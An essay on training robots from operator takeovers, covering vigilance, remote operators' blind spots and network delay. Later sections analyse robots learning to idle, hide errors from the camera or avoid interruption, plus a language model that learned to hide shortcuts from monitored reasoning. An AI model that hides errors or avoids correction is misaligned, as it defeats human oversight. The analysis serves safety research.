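If a person has to watch, the simplest addition to the log is a record of where they were looking. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Learning software would need the full gaze record, not just the alerts, because 16 of the operator's 23 downward looks in the last three minutes before the crash were shorter than 3 seconds. The software could then remove the "good" label from steps that nobody saw, or give those steps less weight. But gaze is only a partial measure of attention. If Dewis and colleagues are right, people miss many rare targets because their minds wander.

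Logging the operator's inputs is less useful. The Tempe operator didn't touch the car's tablet for the last 19 minutes, but the tablet never required her to, so an attentive operator might have left the same record.

Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, while urging people to be attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Uber required a break only after 4.5 hours of driving. But shorter shifts might not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes and was streaming the show from the start.

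Another remedy, from *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, is to return control to the operator from time to time. This would have little downside with a learning robot, because each period of manual control also serves as a demonstration.

Uber also went back to using two operators per car. In its report, the NTSB criticized Uber for removing a layer of safety by switching to a single operator about five months before the crash. Laboratory results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. Detection rose only when they inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the normal images, and this also raised false alarms.

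### Planting errors to measure attention

Airport security uses a related method called threat image projection. The software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterward whether they spotted the weapons. This makes targets less rare and produces a record of how many each screener misses.

The evidence that planted targets improve detection is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which examines a similar remedy, calls the effect particularly stubborn. Planted errors can still help measure attention, even if they don't improve it.

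A dishwasher arm could test the operator's attention by occasionally lowering a plastic plate toward an occupied slot, stopping by itself just before contact if the operator didn't react. The training software would have to exclude these planted errors. Otherwise, EIL would label an unnoticed one good, and RLIF would penalize the robot for an error that its policy didn't choose. Planted errors also raise the error rate. If they double it from 2% to 4%, they measure attention at 4%, when the operator is probably more attentive than at 2%.

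Inspecting random silent stretches avoids that problem but is slow when errors are rare. If an arm makes errors in 2% of stretches and the operator misses them at the rate Fleck and Mitroff found for rare targets, about one in every 160 silent stretches would contain an error. About 80 planted errors are enough to estimate a miss rate of 30% to within 10 percentage points. At six planted errors an hour, that takes a little over 13 hours per operator for each condition.

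The most useful experiment would have the same operators supervise two robots, one that makes errors in 20% of stretches and one that makes them in 2%, with the same kinds of planted errors in both. It would record gaze and needless takeovers, and report miss rates separately for each kind of error and for the start and end of a shift. Because the second robot's error rate is ten times lower, operators would miss more errors with it only if their miss rate rose more than tenfold. For example, an operator who missed 5% of the first robot's errors and 60% of the second's would miss 10 errors per 1,000 stretches with the first and 12 with the second. If operators already miss more than 10% of the first robot's errors, a tenfold rise is impossible, so the stretches without intervention would contain fewer errors as the robot improved. The drop in takeovers would still exaggerate the improvement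 if operators also became less attentive.

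## What remote operators cannot see

An operator standing beside the dishwasher arm can lean over to check a plate, or hear it knock against the rack. A remote operator has only what the cameras and sensors send. If a plate chips on the side facing away from the camera, even an operator who never looks away from the screen will not object. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argues that the standard classifications of automated driving should cover remote operation, because remote drivers' awareness of a situation differs so much from that of drivers inside the car.

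Lapses of attention come and go, but a blind spot hides the same faults every time. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 stretches are bad, and that only half of the faults show up on the screen. The operator catches 81% of the visible faults and takes over needlessly in 5% of the stretches that look fine:

| Kind of stretch | Number | Left without a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 800 | 760 |
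| Bad, with a visible fault | 100 | 19 |
| Bad, with an invisible fault | 100 | 95 |

About 13% of the stretches without operator intervention are bad, and five out of six of those contain a fault the operator can't see. A policy trained to copy these stretches would see few examples of the visible faults but nearly all of the invisible ones. A policy that learns to avoid takeovers might even learn to make its faults where the camera can't show them. Collecting more sessions with the same camera wouldn't change these proportions.

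### Depth and the edge of the frame

A flat image makes distance hard to judge. Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, had 18 people drive a car-sized vehicle around an obstacle course from a control station beside the track. Each person drove one lap with each of three displays: video from three cameras, an overhead view built from a laser scanner's distance measurements, and a combination of scanner and front camera.

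| Display | Distance from the stop line | Collisions | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 44.8 cm | 1.53 | 149 s |
| Laser scanner | 27.9 cm | 1.88 | 168 s |
| Both | 26.7 cm | 1.65 | 144 s |

Drivers stopped about 40% closer to the line with the scanner, but the only significant difference the paper reports is in lap time, between the scanner alone and the combined display. Drivers had the fewest collisions with cameras alone, though the differences in collisions were not significant. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the combined display maximizes safety margins. Better depth information seems to have helped drivers judge their distance from the line, but it did not clearly help them avoid obstacles.

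A dishwasher arm works at a much smaller scale, so the distances don't apply to it. But its operator also has to judge from an image whether a plate will clear a glass, and won't intervene if the gap looks wide enough.

The operator also gets no warning of what happens outside the frame, such as the arm's elbow pushing a glass toward the edge of the counter. Extra cameras help only if the operator can combine what they show. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026) lists as a limitation of its setup that operators had to piece together the robot's surroundings from several camera views in separate windows.

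### Touch and hidden damage

Drivers inside a car feel the slope of the road and the car's speed. Remote drivers have to get this kind of information some other way, so *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) recommends asking them specifically about it. The dishwasher operator cannot feel how hard the gripper is squeezing a wine glass or whether a plate is scraping along the rack.

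It is less clear how much touch would help someone judge the result. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated two robot arms fitting a peg into a socket. About 32% of the attempts that the robot's own check logged as successes had actually failed. Software using the speeds of the arms' joints caught 65% of these failures, and software using a camera image of the final position caught 94%. Adding force measurements to the joint data made no measurable difference.

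A camera may therefore be the better tool for checking where an object ended up. However, Bedi's simulator had no sensor noise, the only peg failures were pegs that weren't properly seated, and no object could crack. A glass with a hairline fracture from a tight grip would still stand in the right place, so a final image would show nothing wrong unless the crack caught the light.

Software that checks the robot's work from images has trouble with some of the same faults. *Guardian* (2025) tests a vision-language model as a failure detector. The model caught 96% of the failures in which the robot made no progress, but only 61% of those in which the robot handled the right object and left it in the wrong state or place. The tilted mug is a failure of the second kind. The monitor in *FRAMES* (2026) did better, catching 48 of 50 failures by a humanoid robot. In the two it missed, the robot had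 failed to grasp the object, and the monitor classified the attempt as still in progress.

Contamination is even harder to see. A plate with a thin film of raw egg may look clean both on the screen and to a person standing next to the rack.

### How old the picture is

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes how delay builds up in remote control as the command crosses the network, the software processes it, the robot moves and the video travels back. The delay makes operators misjudge where the robot is, so they overshoot, wait for the video to catch up and then correct in the opposite direction. The effect is strongest in fine work. If this happens during a takeover, HG-DAgger and Sirius will copy the overshoot along with the correction.

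Robotaxi companies' figures give an idea of realistic network delays. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, gives average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the remote worker but only 80 to travel back.

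Suppose the dishwasher operator works in another city, with a round-trip network lag of 0.3 seconds, and reacts in 1 second, twice as fast as Sirius's operator. The takeover begins 1.3 seconds after the error. By then, a robot running at ten steps a second has taken 13 steps, and an arm moving at 0.5 meters per second has traveled 0.65 meters, more than the width of a standard dishwasher.

A fixed pre-takeover window of 13 steps would handle this case perfectly. But neither network lag nor reaction time is constant. If the error always begins at step 100, the labels might come out like this:

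| Network lag | Reaction time | Takeover begins | Steps labeled bad | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.7 s | Step 109 | 96–108 | 96–99 were acceptable |
| 0.3 s | 1.0 s | Step 113 | 100–112 | None |
| 1.0 s | 1.0 s | Step 120 | 107–119 | 100–106 were bad but count as good |

The last row is the most harmful case. The arm made its mistake in steps 100 to 106, and the later steps may only be the consequences. EIL would label those seven steps good, and Sirius would train the arm to copy them. A window of 20 steps would correct this, but it would also cover 7 acceptable steps in the second row and 11 in the first. Sirius would only discard those acceptable steps, while EIL would train the arm to avoid them.

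Software can correct for part of this by recording when each image reached the operator's screen and when the operator's command reached the robot, then shifting the window by the measured network lag. Reaction time, which accounts for 10 of the 13 steps in the example, would still vary.

Delay can also prevent a takeover altogether. A half-second scrape ends before the operator can respond, so they may see no point in taking over. The log then records no intervention, even though the operator saw the scrape and disapproved.

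In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick while the software delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy first got significantly worse at delays of between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The participants' brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which the researchers interpret as early perception of the delay.

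This test involved steering, though, while a supervisor mostly watches. People who steer can notice lag because the robot responds late to their own movements. Without that cue, someone watching a robot act on its own can't tell a picture that is half a second old from a current one.

### What the robot will do next

Even a current picture shows only what the robot has done so far. Habibian and colleagues note that, in the worst case, people can't predict how a learning robot will behave until after extensive testing. An operator who sees the arm holding a mug at an angle doesn't know whether it will straighten the mug or let go, so their silence may only reflect a guess about the next movement.

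Some newer systems choose their movements in half-second chunks, so the software could draw the next chunk on the video before the arm carries it out. With the delays above, the operator would then take over 8 steps after the error instead of 13. To stop the movement before it began, the operator would need a preview of more than 1.3 seconds, and a policy that reacts to new images may have chosen a different movement by then.

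*Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* proposes a related display for delays of several seconds. It would show the robot at its last confirmed position, at the position the operator has commanded and at the position the software predicts. This should keep operators from mistaking an old position for the current one, but a prediction can't include an obstacle that no sensor has detected.

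### Remote staff who misjudged a scene

On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, states that the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No," and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. Nobody was hurt.

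The NTSB has not determined why the worker got it wrong. Senator Markey's office suggests that a slow connection may have delivered outdated information. Ordinary delay is an unlikely explanation, because the worker was in Michigan and Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers. An image that old would have shown the same bus with the same signals. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the worker answered, which may have made the scene look normal, but this is a guess. The worker may also have had a poor view or not looked carefully.

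Remote staff are probably only part of the problem. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator is examining whether Waymo's software update fixed a defect that could make its cars slow or stop for school buses and then pass them. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle.

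In three other cases, remote operators were driving the car themselves. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the crashes, based on Tesla's reports to the regulator:

| Date | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A metal fence, after climbing a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
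| May 2026 | A "hidden tree stump" on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

These operators had taken control to get a stuck car moving, so they were presumably looking at the screen. The stump is the clearest example of an object that an alert person missed, although we can't tell from Tesla's description whether someone at the scene would have seen it. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators take over, so we can't calculate their crash rate.

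None of these incidents involved an operator staying silent. The Waymo worker answered a direct question about one feature of the scene and still got it wrong. A dishwasher operator who says nothing about a mug hasn't had to check whether it is tilted, so their silence is weaker evidence than the Waymo worker's mistaken "No."

Some companies do not treat an operator's silence as approval. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Markey in a letter that its remote staff respond when a truck requests help. If nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, instead of continuing with the action that prompted the request.

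### Privacy limits in the home

The owner of a home robot may want to limit what its operators see. 1X has people in virtual reality headsets control its humanoid household robot, NEO, for some chores. DroneXL (2025) reports that owners use an app to schedule when operators can take control and to mark no-go zones, and that 1X blurs faces. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes the blurring only as something the robot can potentially do. The article also reports that 1X's chief executive presents privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data the owner gives up.

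Scheduled hours, face blurring and no-go zones are sensible protections, but each would cause problems for a method that counted silence as approval. An operator can't take control outside the scheduled hours, so silence then isn't evidence of approval. If the robot swings a pan past someone's head while an operator is watching, the blurring keeps the operator from seeing whether the person was frightened. A no-go zone keeps the robot out of a room, but water from a spill can still run under the door, where the operator won't see it.

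The log would need to record these restrictions. Otherwise, a step without intervention in a home with strict settings would look the same as one in a home where the operator could see everything. The software could withhold the good label whenever no operator had access or a blurred person was within reach of the arm. It could also ask the residents, who will find the tilted mug when they unload the dishwasher. Their complaint would be better evidence about the mug than the lack of intervention by an operator who had left hours earlier.

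### How far better sensing would help

Better equipment can largely solve these problems when an affordable sensor can detect the fault as it happens. A second camera can show the far side of the plate, a laser scanner can measure depth, and a vibrating controller can signal a scrape. Old intervention data therefore deserves less trust than new data from a better-equipped station.

The operator still has to notice what the sensors pick up. In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), which tests an interface for assisting automated vehicles, several participants said the live video held their attention so strongly that they might miss a warning sign beside it. The researchers suggest keeping elements beside the video to a minimum and placing the important ones on top of it. Adding sensor readings around the edge of the screen could therefore fail to make the operator's lack of intervention much more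 informative.

Suppose engineers add a force sensor to the gripper but send its readings only to the policy. The policy can now distinguish a gentle grip from a crushing one. The operator still can't and doesn't intervene, so both grips are labeled as good. Showing the operator the readings would help, provided the operator knows how much force a wine glass can take.

Any live display leaves some gaps. A cracked glass may not break until next week, and no camera reveals bacteria on a plate. Reaction time and network delay also can't be reduced to zero. For these problems, inspecting the results later is more useful than improving the display.

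### Comparing the operator with an inspector

The best way to measure what remote operators cannot see would be to have someone inspect the robot's work on site while an operator supervises it remotely as usual. The inspector would stand near the dishwasher arm, note every fault without telling the operator, and examine the dishes afterward. For each fault that did not lead the operator to take over, reviewers would replay the exact video and sensor display the operator had, slowly and as often as they liked. If they couldn't find the fault, the operator could not have been expected to see it. If they found it easily, the explanation would be that the operator overlooked it, tolerated it or had too little time to respond.

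With the proportions in the first example, about 310 silent stretches would contain 40 faults. If the reviewers found 25 of them, an estimated 38% of faults would be invisible, give or take 15 percentage points. Repeating the test with a second camera, a force display or a different delay would show which change affects this share most.

The researchers would have to separate the effect of the view from differences between people, since a fussy inspector would find more faults than a relaxed operator even from the same spot. Having the same people alternate between the two roles would remove most of this problem. The researchers could also pause some runs and ask the remote operator about the scene, such as which slots are occupied. Linkov and Vanžura consider such interruptions useful on a closed course but unsuitable for public roads, and a stationary robot arm can usually stop safely.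 *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) uses a less disruptive method, in which participants report the hazards they perceived after each trial.

Some companies may already have had people in place to make the comparison on real roads. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both the fence crash and the barricade crash. A log of when such monitors disagreed with the remote operator would provide the comparison, as long as the monitors reported disagreements even when they decided not to step in.

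## Whether robots learn to avoid takeovers without behaving well

A robot arm that hovers above the dishwasher rack all day never chips a plate, so an operator who steps in only to prevent damage will not take over. RLIF would give each of those runs the highest possible score. Inattention and poor views already limit what an operator notices, and training adds another difficulty because the robot's behavior changes in response to takeovers. Takeovers can become rarer because the robot works better, but also because it does less, makes its errors where nobody sees them, or makes the operator less likely to step in.

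### The policies that nobody interrupts

Pronovost and colleagues analyze this problem by describing a policy in terms of how the robot spends its time. For every pair of state and action, they take the share of time the robot spends in that state taking that action, with later steps counting for less. The full table of shares is the policy's visitation distribution:

$$
d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)
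$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. In a toy example with one state and three actions, a robot arm loading a dishwasher can place a dish gently, hover, or bang a dish against the rack. A policy that does these 60%, 30% and 10% of the time has the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The possible distributions fill a triangle, and each corner represents a policy that always takes the same action. With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a polytope, a shape with flat sides in many dimensions.

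The operator's habits enter as φ(s, a), the probability of an intervention for each pair. The intervention rate is then a weighted sum of the shares:

$$
\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\varphi(s,a)
$$

A weighted sum over a polytope is lowest on one of its faces, which can be a corner, an edge or a whole side. Similarly, a block held against a table touches it at a corner, along an edge or with a whole side, depending on its tilt, and all the points that touch are equally low.

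If the operator in the toy example stops only the banging, every policy that never bangs a dish achieves the lowest possible intervention rate, zero. These policies form one edge of the triangle, which runs from always placing dishes to always hovering. If the operator also stops the hovering, only the corner where the arm always places dishes has an intervention rate of zero.

Pronovost and colleagues describe two extremes. If the operator intervenes on every action that differs from the single best one, only the best policy avoids all interventions, so a robot that minimizes them has to learn the task. If the operator objects to just one bad action in one state, a large number of policies avoid interventions, including many that never do anything useful. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an operator is by the largest difference in true task reward between two policies that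 minimize interventions. When that difference is small, it hardly matters which of these policies training finds.

The geometry also gives a reason to doubt labels for single steps. An action can carry no risk of immediate intervention and still lead to a state where one is unavoidable. A policy that avoids all interventions can't take that action, but EIL would label it good if the takeover came more than 15 steps later.

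### Why no selection rule suits every task

When the face holds many policies, the training method has to choose among them. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing is right for every task. Any other policy on the face that spends its time differently from the chosen one must give a larger or smaller share of its time to some action in some state. If the share is larger, the other policy does better on a task that rewards only that action in that state, and if it is smaller, the other policy does better on a task that only penalizes it.

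In the toy dishwasher, a rule that picks hovering fails when the task is to load dishes, and a rule that picks loading fails when the task is to keep still. The proof is easy because it allows any task, including ones nobody would want done. It shows that a good choice needs information about the task that the interventions haven't supplied, but it doesn't show that all rules are equally good in practice.

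RLIF's learning algorithm favors randomness, so among policies that nobody interrupts, it selects the one that acts most randomly. This bias toward randomness was not designed for choosing among such policies. In the toy example, the robot would place dishes half the time and hover the other half.

### The lander that avoided the ground

Pronovost and colleagues tested this with the lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a landing area. They programmed an operator to stop the craft only when it descended too fast near the ground. They set the limits by finding combinations of speed and height that an expert policy never reached in its flights, so the rule didn't interrupt good landings.

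A lander can satisfy this rule by landing slowly or by never approaching the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided interventions as intended but did not land. The results also varied a lot between training runs, as one would expect when many different behaviors get the same score.

The problem would not show up in a log of such flights, because the log would contain no stop signals. EIL would therefore label every step good, and Sirius would train the next policy to copy those steps.

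In a milder case, a simulated running robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down while moving forward slowly, even though its operator judged every action by how far its value fell below that of the best action. A general standard of quality can therefore also allow poor behavior if the operator tolerates too large a gap.

### Staying close to an earlier policy

The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose is residual intervention fine-tuning, or RIFT. It starts from a prior policy, π₀, which already has some skill, usually from copying demonstrations. Training then maximizes

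$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\varphi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]
$$

D_KL measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the prior's, and ω sets the weight given to that difference. For the lander, ω is 0.001.

Suppose the prior in the toy dishwasher example places dishes 70% of the time, hovers 20% and bangs them 10%, and the operator stops only the banging. With a very small ω, RIFT removes the banging and keeps the ratio between the other two actions, so the arm places dishes 78% of the time and hovers 22%. If the prior had instead hovered 70% of the time and placed dishes 20%, the new policy would hover 78% of the time.

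RIFT learned to land with the operator who stopped only fast descents. In further tests, the rule also stopped some descents the expert would have made. RIFT then came down more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt after missing the first. This is encouraging because it means staying close to a prior doesn't limit the robot to copying it.

RIFT's advantage over RLIF was largest when the prior was good and the interventions carried little information. RIFT was also the method that held up in the earlier tests with delayed stops. The next table shows success rates when the operator makes random errors. The probability of a missed stop applies to each bad step, and the probability of a false alarm applies to a whole run.

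| Probability of error | RLIF, missed stops | RIFT, missed stops | RLIF, false alarms | RIFT, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 99% | 58% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 99% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 53% | 97% | 38% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 95% | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's figures are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so their rises and falls don't mean much. False alarms hurt RIFT more than missed stops do, because each false alarm ends the run and the robot never sees what would have happened next.

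RIFT works even when the operator misses 99% of bad steps because random misses shrink the average penalty by the same factor for every bad action, so the same policies still have the lowest intervention rate. A blind spot affects only some bad actions. If the camera never shows the far side of a plate, φ is zero for every chip on that side, and policies that chip plates there join the face. The robustness in the table therefore gives no assurance to a remote operator with one fixed camera.

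### What RIFT depends on

RIFT needs a prior that contains information about the task beyond what the interventions provide. If the prior acts at random, RIFT reduces to RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues also trained a prior from scratch on only the interventions. It succeeded in nearly half of its runs, and RIFT barely changed that rate because the prior added no such information.

The robot also keeps the prior's faults if the operator doesn't intervene to correct them. When the simulated operator's rule covered only the lander's horizontal movement, the lander trained with RIFT sometimes crashed into the ground. Similarly, an arm whose prior tilts mugs would keep tilting them if the operator didn't intervene.

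The paper's formal guarantee is weaker than its phrase "provable improvement" suggests. It shows that the intervention rate won't rise above the prior's, but a robot can have a low intervention rate without doing the task, as the lander did. Another result limits the loss of task reward, but the limit includes the logarithm of the number of actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are three or more actions, the limit is higher than the largest possible loss.

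All the operators were simulated, which Pronovost and colleagues list as a limitation. The amount of training is also a practical obstacle. The lander runs took 2.5 million steps, which would take about 69 hours of supervised work at the dishwasher's ten steps a second.

A learner relies less on a prior when a task reward is available. A lander rewarded for landing, for example, would gain nothing by staying in the air. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) combines emergency stops with an ordinary reward. The stops keep the learner out of states it doesn't need to visit, which greatly reduces the experience it needs but makes the final policy slightly worse.

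### Errors that move out of view

Anyone can spot an idle robot arm by checking whether the dishes are in the rack, but an arm that does the work and makes its errors where the operator can't see them is harder to catch.

The best-known example comes from a system that learned from comparisons, not takeovers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without giving them a reward function. A person chose the better of two short clips, repeatedly, software fitted a reward to those choices, and reinforcement learning maximized the fitted reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place its hand in front of the object as seen by the camera, which looked like a grasp in the clips.

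This happened without anyone programming the robot to deceive. The people judged what the camera showed, and a hand held between the camera and the object looked as good as a real grasp. Because the researchers already knew what was wrong, they could fix it by adding thick white lines to the image, which made depth easier to judge.

Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general account of training on the judgments of people who see only part of what happened. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its value as the evaluators believe it to be. The two differ by the evaluators' average overestimate, E⁺, and their average underestimate, E⁻:

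$$
J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi)
$$

Training maximizes J_obs. If the resulting policy is worse than the best one but looks at least as good, the difference has to come from the last two terms. Either the evaluators overestimate it more than they would the best policy, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less. The latter can happen through what they call overjustification, where effort goes into making a good impression.

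A remote operator who judges how the arm handles a plate might see the options like this:

| What the arm does | True value | Value the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Places the plate gently | 8 | 6 |
| Places it gently, then turns it toward the camera | 7 | 7 |
| Places it quickly and scrapes the far side | 3 | 7.5 |

Gentle placement scores only 6 because the operator can't tell whether the plate is properly seated. A robot trained on these judgments would learn the scrape, which is an example of deceptive inflation. If a second camera made the scrape visible, the robot would instead learn to turn the plate toward the camera, which wastes time but does no damage.

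The theory concerns explicit judgments of whole runs, so it doesn't apply exactly to takeovers. But operators also decide when to take over based on what they can see. Under RLIF, a hidden scrape and a gentle placement both score 0, so the method alone doesn't favor either. Needless takeovers can make hidden placements score higher than visible ones. If the operator interrupts 5% of good placements in full view but none behind a large pot, placements average −0.05 in view and 0 behind the pot. The arm would learn to work behind the pot, where the operator wouldn't see its errors and so wouldn't take over.

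Errors could also shift to times when the operator isn't looking. If one of the arm's cameras shows the operator's face, the policy can use it to predict whether a risky movement will lead to a takeover. RLIF would then discourage risky movements only while the operator is looking. This is an inference from how the method works, and no robot experiment here has shown it.

An analogous result comes from language models. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, separate from Google's production models, in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. In that run, words about shortcuts became 61% rarer, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

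### Learners that avoid the operator's control

A robot might also have fewer takeovers because its behavior affects the operator. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* studies a related problem in theory. In its example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, outdoor work earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

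The robot learned to avoid interruptions because they reduced the reward it earned, even though nobody penalized it for being shut down. Orseau and Armstrong warn that a learner might also avoid interruptions by disabling the stop button, but they don't demonstrate this.

Their remedy is a learner that chooses actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them. Whether a method has this property depends on how it updates its values. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, use these targets:

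$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')\\
\text{Sarsa:}\quad & r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})
\end{aligned}
$$

Sarsa updates its value estimate for each step using the action the robot takes next. If an interruption forces that action and its value is low, the estimate for the earlier step falls, and the robot learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Q-learning uses the best available action instead, so a forced action doesn't change the estimate for the earlier step. Orseau and Armstrong show that the same is true of Sarsa if it uses the action its own policy would have chosen.

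RLIF, by contrast, is designed to teach the robot to avoid takeovers. Its algorithm is also off-policy, but its reward includes a penalty for them. HIL-SERL comes closer to indifference because it scores behavior by the outcome. A robot that is indifferent to interruptions has no incentive to prevent them, but it also learns nothing from a person's decision to step in.

The theory's conditions are hard to meet on a real robot. The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states, and the robot must try every action in every state infinitely often. The stop button must also fail occasionally, so that frequent interruptions don't prevent exploration. Under one schedule in the paper, with the largest constant it allows, the robot would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller constant would lower that figure but slow exploration.

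A robot could influence its operator in much milder ways than disabling a button. An arm might learn to carry a full tray in a position where the operator would risk dropping it by taking over. In MILE's model, taking over would then require more effort, so takeovers would fall even though the operator liked the behavior no better. This example is hypothetical, and the support for it is theoretical. Simulated robots have learned to do nothing useful and to appear to grasp an object, though the false grasp was learned from people's comparisons of clips, not from takeovers.

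### Learning from predicted takeovers

In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a real robot to test a method that discourages takeovers without making avoiding them the only goal. Their system, WHIRL, controls an arm and a hand with 16 joints. The operator steers the arm with a 3D mouse and the hand with a glove, and takes over by pressing a foot pedal.

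A small model learns to predict what will follow each action, including whether the operator will be in control on the next step. Part of the policy's training then favors actions with a high value of

$$
J = \hat r - \hat d - 0.4\,\hat p - u
$$

Here r̂ is the predicted task reward, d̂ the probability that the run ends, p̂ the probability of a takeover, and u the model's uncertainty.

Yin and colleagues keep p̂ out of the reward and the value function because it predicts one operator's habits, not how serious a mistake is. If p̂ were in the value function, its errors would spread backward to earlier steps, as RLIF's penalty does, and could teach the hand to avoid even harmless approach movements. Their design prevents that spread, but p̂ still affects which actions the policy selects, so the operator's habits still shape the final behavior.

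The hand is also less likely to learn to stay idle because it earns a reward for completing the task and because its policy can only add corrections to a frozen policy cloned from 15 to 30 demonstrations. As in RIFT, this prior helps determine what the robot does when nobody intervenes.

The table gives successful attempts in the final tests. The two middle columns show results for the cloned policy with reinforcement learning added, first without human takeovers and then with them.

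| Task | Cloned policy | Without takeovers | With takeovers | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 19/30 | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick and place | 13/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Pull a drawer open | 11/20 | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Open a drawer, place an object, close it | 7/20 | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

Across all tasks, WHIRL succeeded in 122 of 130 attempts, compared with 93 for the version with takeovers but no predictive model. That version did no better than the one without takeovers, which succeeded in 95. WHIRL's advantage is clearest on the three picking tasks, while the difference on the two drawer tasks could plausibly be due to chance.

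### Why the intervention rate needs a success rate beside it

On the drawer-pulling task, WHIRL's intervention rate over the last five training episodes was 1.8%, compared with 11.3% for the version without the predictive model. This 84% reduction by itself is weak evidence that the robot behaved well, because the operator was told to take over only if the hand was about to leave its permitted workspace or had lost its grip on the object. A hand that never moved would have an intervention rate of zero.

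The success rate rules out the possibility that the robot learned to avoid takeovers without behaving well. Yin and colleagues measured it with the pedal disabled, so the operator could make an emergency stop but couldn't rescue a run. They also counted running out of time as a failure, so a motionless hand would score 0 out of 20.

The success rate isn't enough on its own either. If the operator can take over, a high rate may reflect the operator's work, and even a rate the robot achieved without help doesn't show how much labor the training took. Success and takeover rates can also miss the same fault. The final tests counted timeouts, drops and workspace violations as failures, so a hand that scratched the drawer while opening it would count as succeeding without a takeover.

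To test whether predicted takeovers caused the improvement, Yin and colleagues trained WHIRL with the weight on p̂ set to zero. They report that its intervention rate fell more slowly than the full system's on two tasks, but they give no success rates for it. This is the study's main weakness, because this comparison most needs both measures. It shows that penalizing predicted takeovers reduced takeovers, but not whether the penalty also improved the robot's work, because the rest of the predictive model could account for the higher success rates.

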